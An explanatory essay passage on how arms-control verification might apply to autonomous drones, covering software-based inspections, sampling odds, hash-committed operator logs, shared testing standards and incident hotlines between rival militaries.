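European regulators can demand a company's records, but no government has that power over a rival's army. New START, which expired in February 2026, was the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. It let inspectors visit a base and count the warheads on a missile, and adding a warhead takes equipment, a crew and time. But a drone that waits for approval can look exactly like one that doesn't. The difference may be a single setting, which its owner can change after the inspectors leave.

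Inspectors could test a drone by cutting its radio link and seeing whether it still attacks new targets. An attack would show that the drone doesn't need approval, but if it doesn't attack, the inspectors have learned only about that drone and the software it had that day. If one drone in 100 has forbidden software and inspectors test 50 chosen at random, they have about a 40 per cent chance of finding at least one that has it. The owner could also make the results useless by installing the software on the whole fleet the next morning.

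Battlefield evidence is ambiguous too. According to Cole and Wilkinson (2026), in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, a Russian drone killed three Ukrainian civilians in July 2026, reportedly the first documented civilian deaths in Ukraine from a weapon with no human involvement. Investigators can check a wreck for a radio and an onboard computer, but a drone that attacked without a working link may still have been striking a target that an operator picked a minute earlier.

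Logs could help inspectors check whether a person supervised an attack. In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that armed forces record what an operator saw and did before each attack. A computer would turn each record into a short code, called a hash. The armed forces would give inspectors the hash immediately and keep the record secret. If someone later disputed an attack, the armed forces could hand over that record, and inspectors could use the hash to check whether anyone had altered it.

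This would show that nobody had rewritten the record afterwards, but not that the record was true or that the army had no other weapons without logs. It also couldn't prove that an officer who pressed "approve" had thought about the decision, although the times would be revealing, since an officer who approved 300 targets in an hour spent an average of 12 seconds on each.

Logs are therefore more useful for supervision within a country, where a court or a legislature can compel people to explain them. In the Minab case, a complete log might show who dismissed the alerts about old intelligence, and how quickly. The Senate bill's record-keeping requirement could make that possible without an agreement with China or Russia.

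Rivals are unlikely to test their real weapons together, because the results would reveal weaknesses. If a test shows that a drone mistakes a plywood model for a tank, the other side will build plywood models. Allies could test together, especially when they use the same software. Rivals could still agree on what to test for, such as what a drone does when it loses contact or finds civilians where it expected soldiers, and each could run the tests at home. Neither could verify the other's results, but their engineers would at least be looking for the same dangerous faults. Cole and Wilkinson want Britain, which plans to spend over $6.6 billion on autonomous systems by 2030, to make testing mandatory and be more open about how it uses military AI.

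An incident hotline is easier to set up, because nobody has to reveal a weapon's design. If an American drone strayed and hit a Chinese patrol boat, Washington could quickly explain that the drone had malfunctioned and say what it was doing to stop the others. The American and Soviet navies set a good precedent in 1972, when they agreed on rules to prevent dangerous encounters at sea. They met every year to go through complaints.

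A hotline works only if someone answers. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The caller may also be lying, since a government would also claim a malfunction after a deliberate attack. A log whose code the other side already held would make the claim easier to believe, so the two proposals would work better together.
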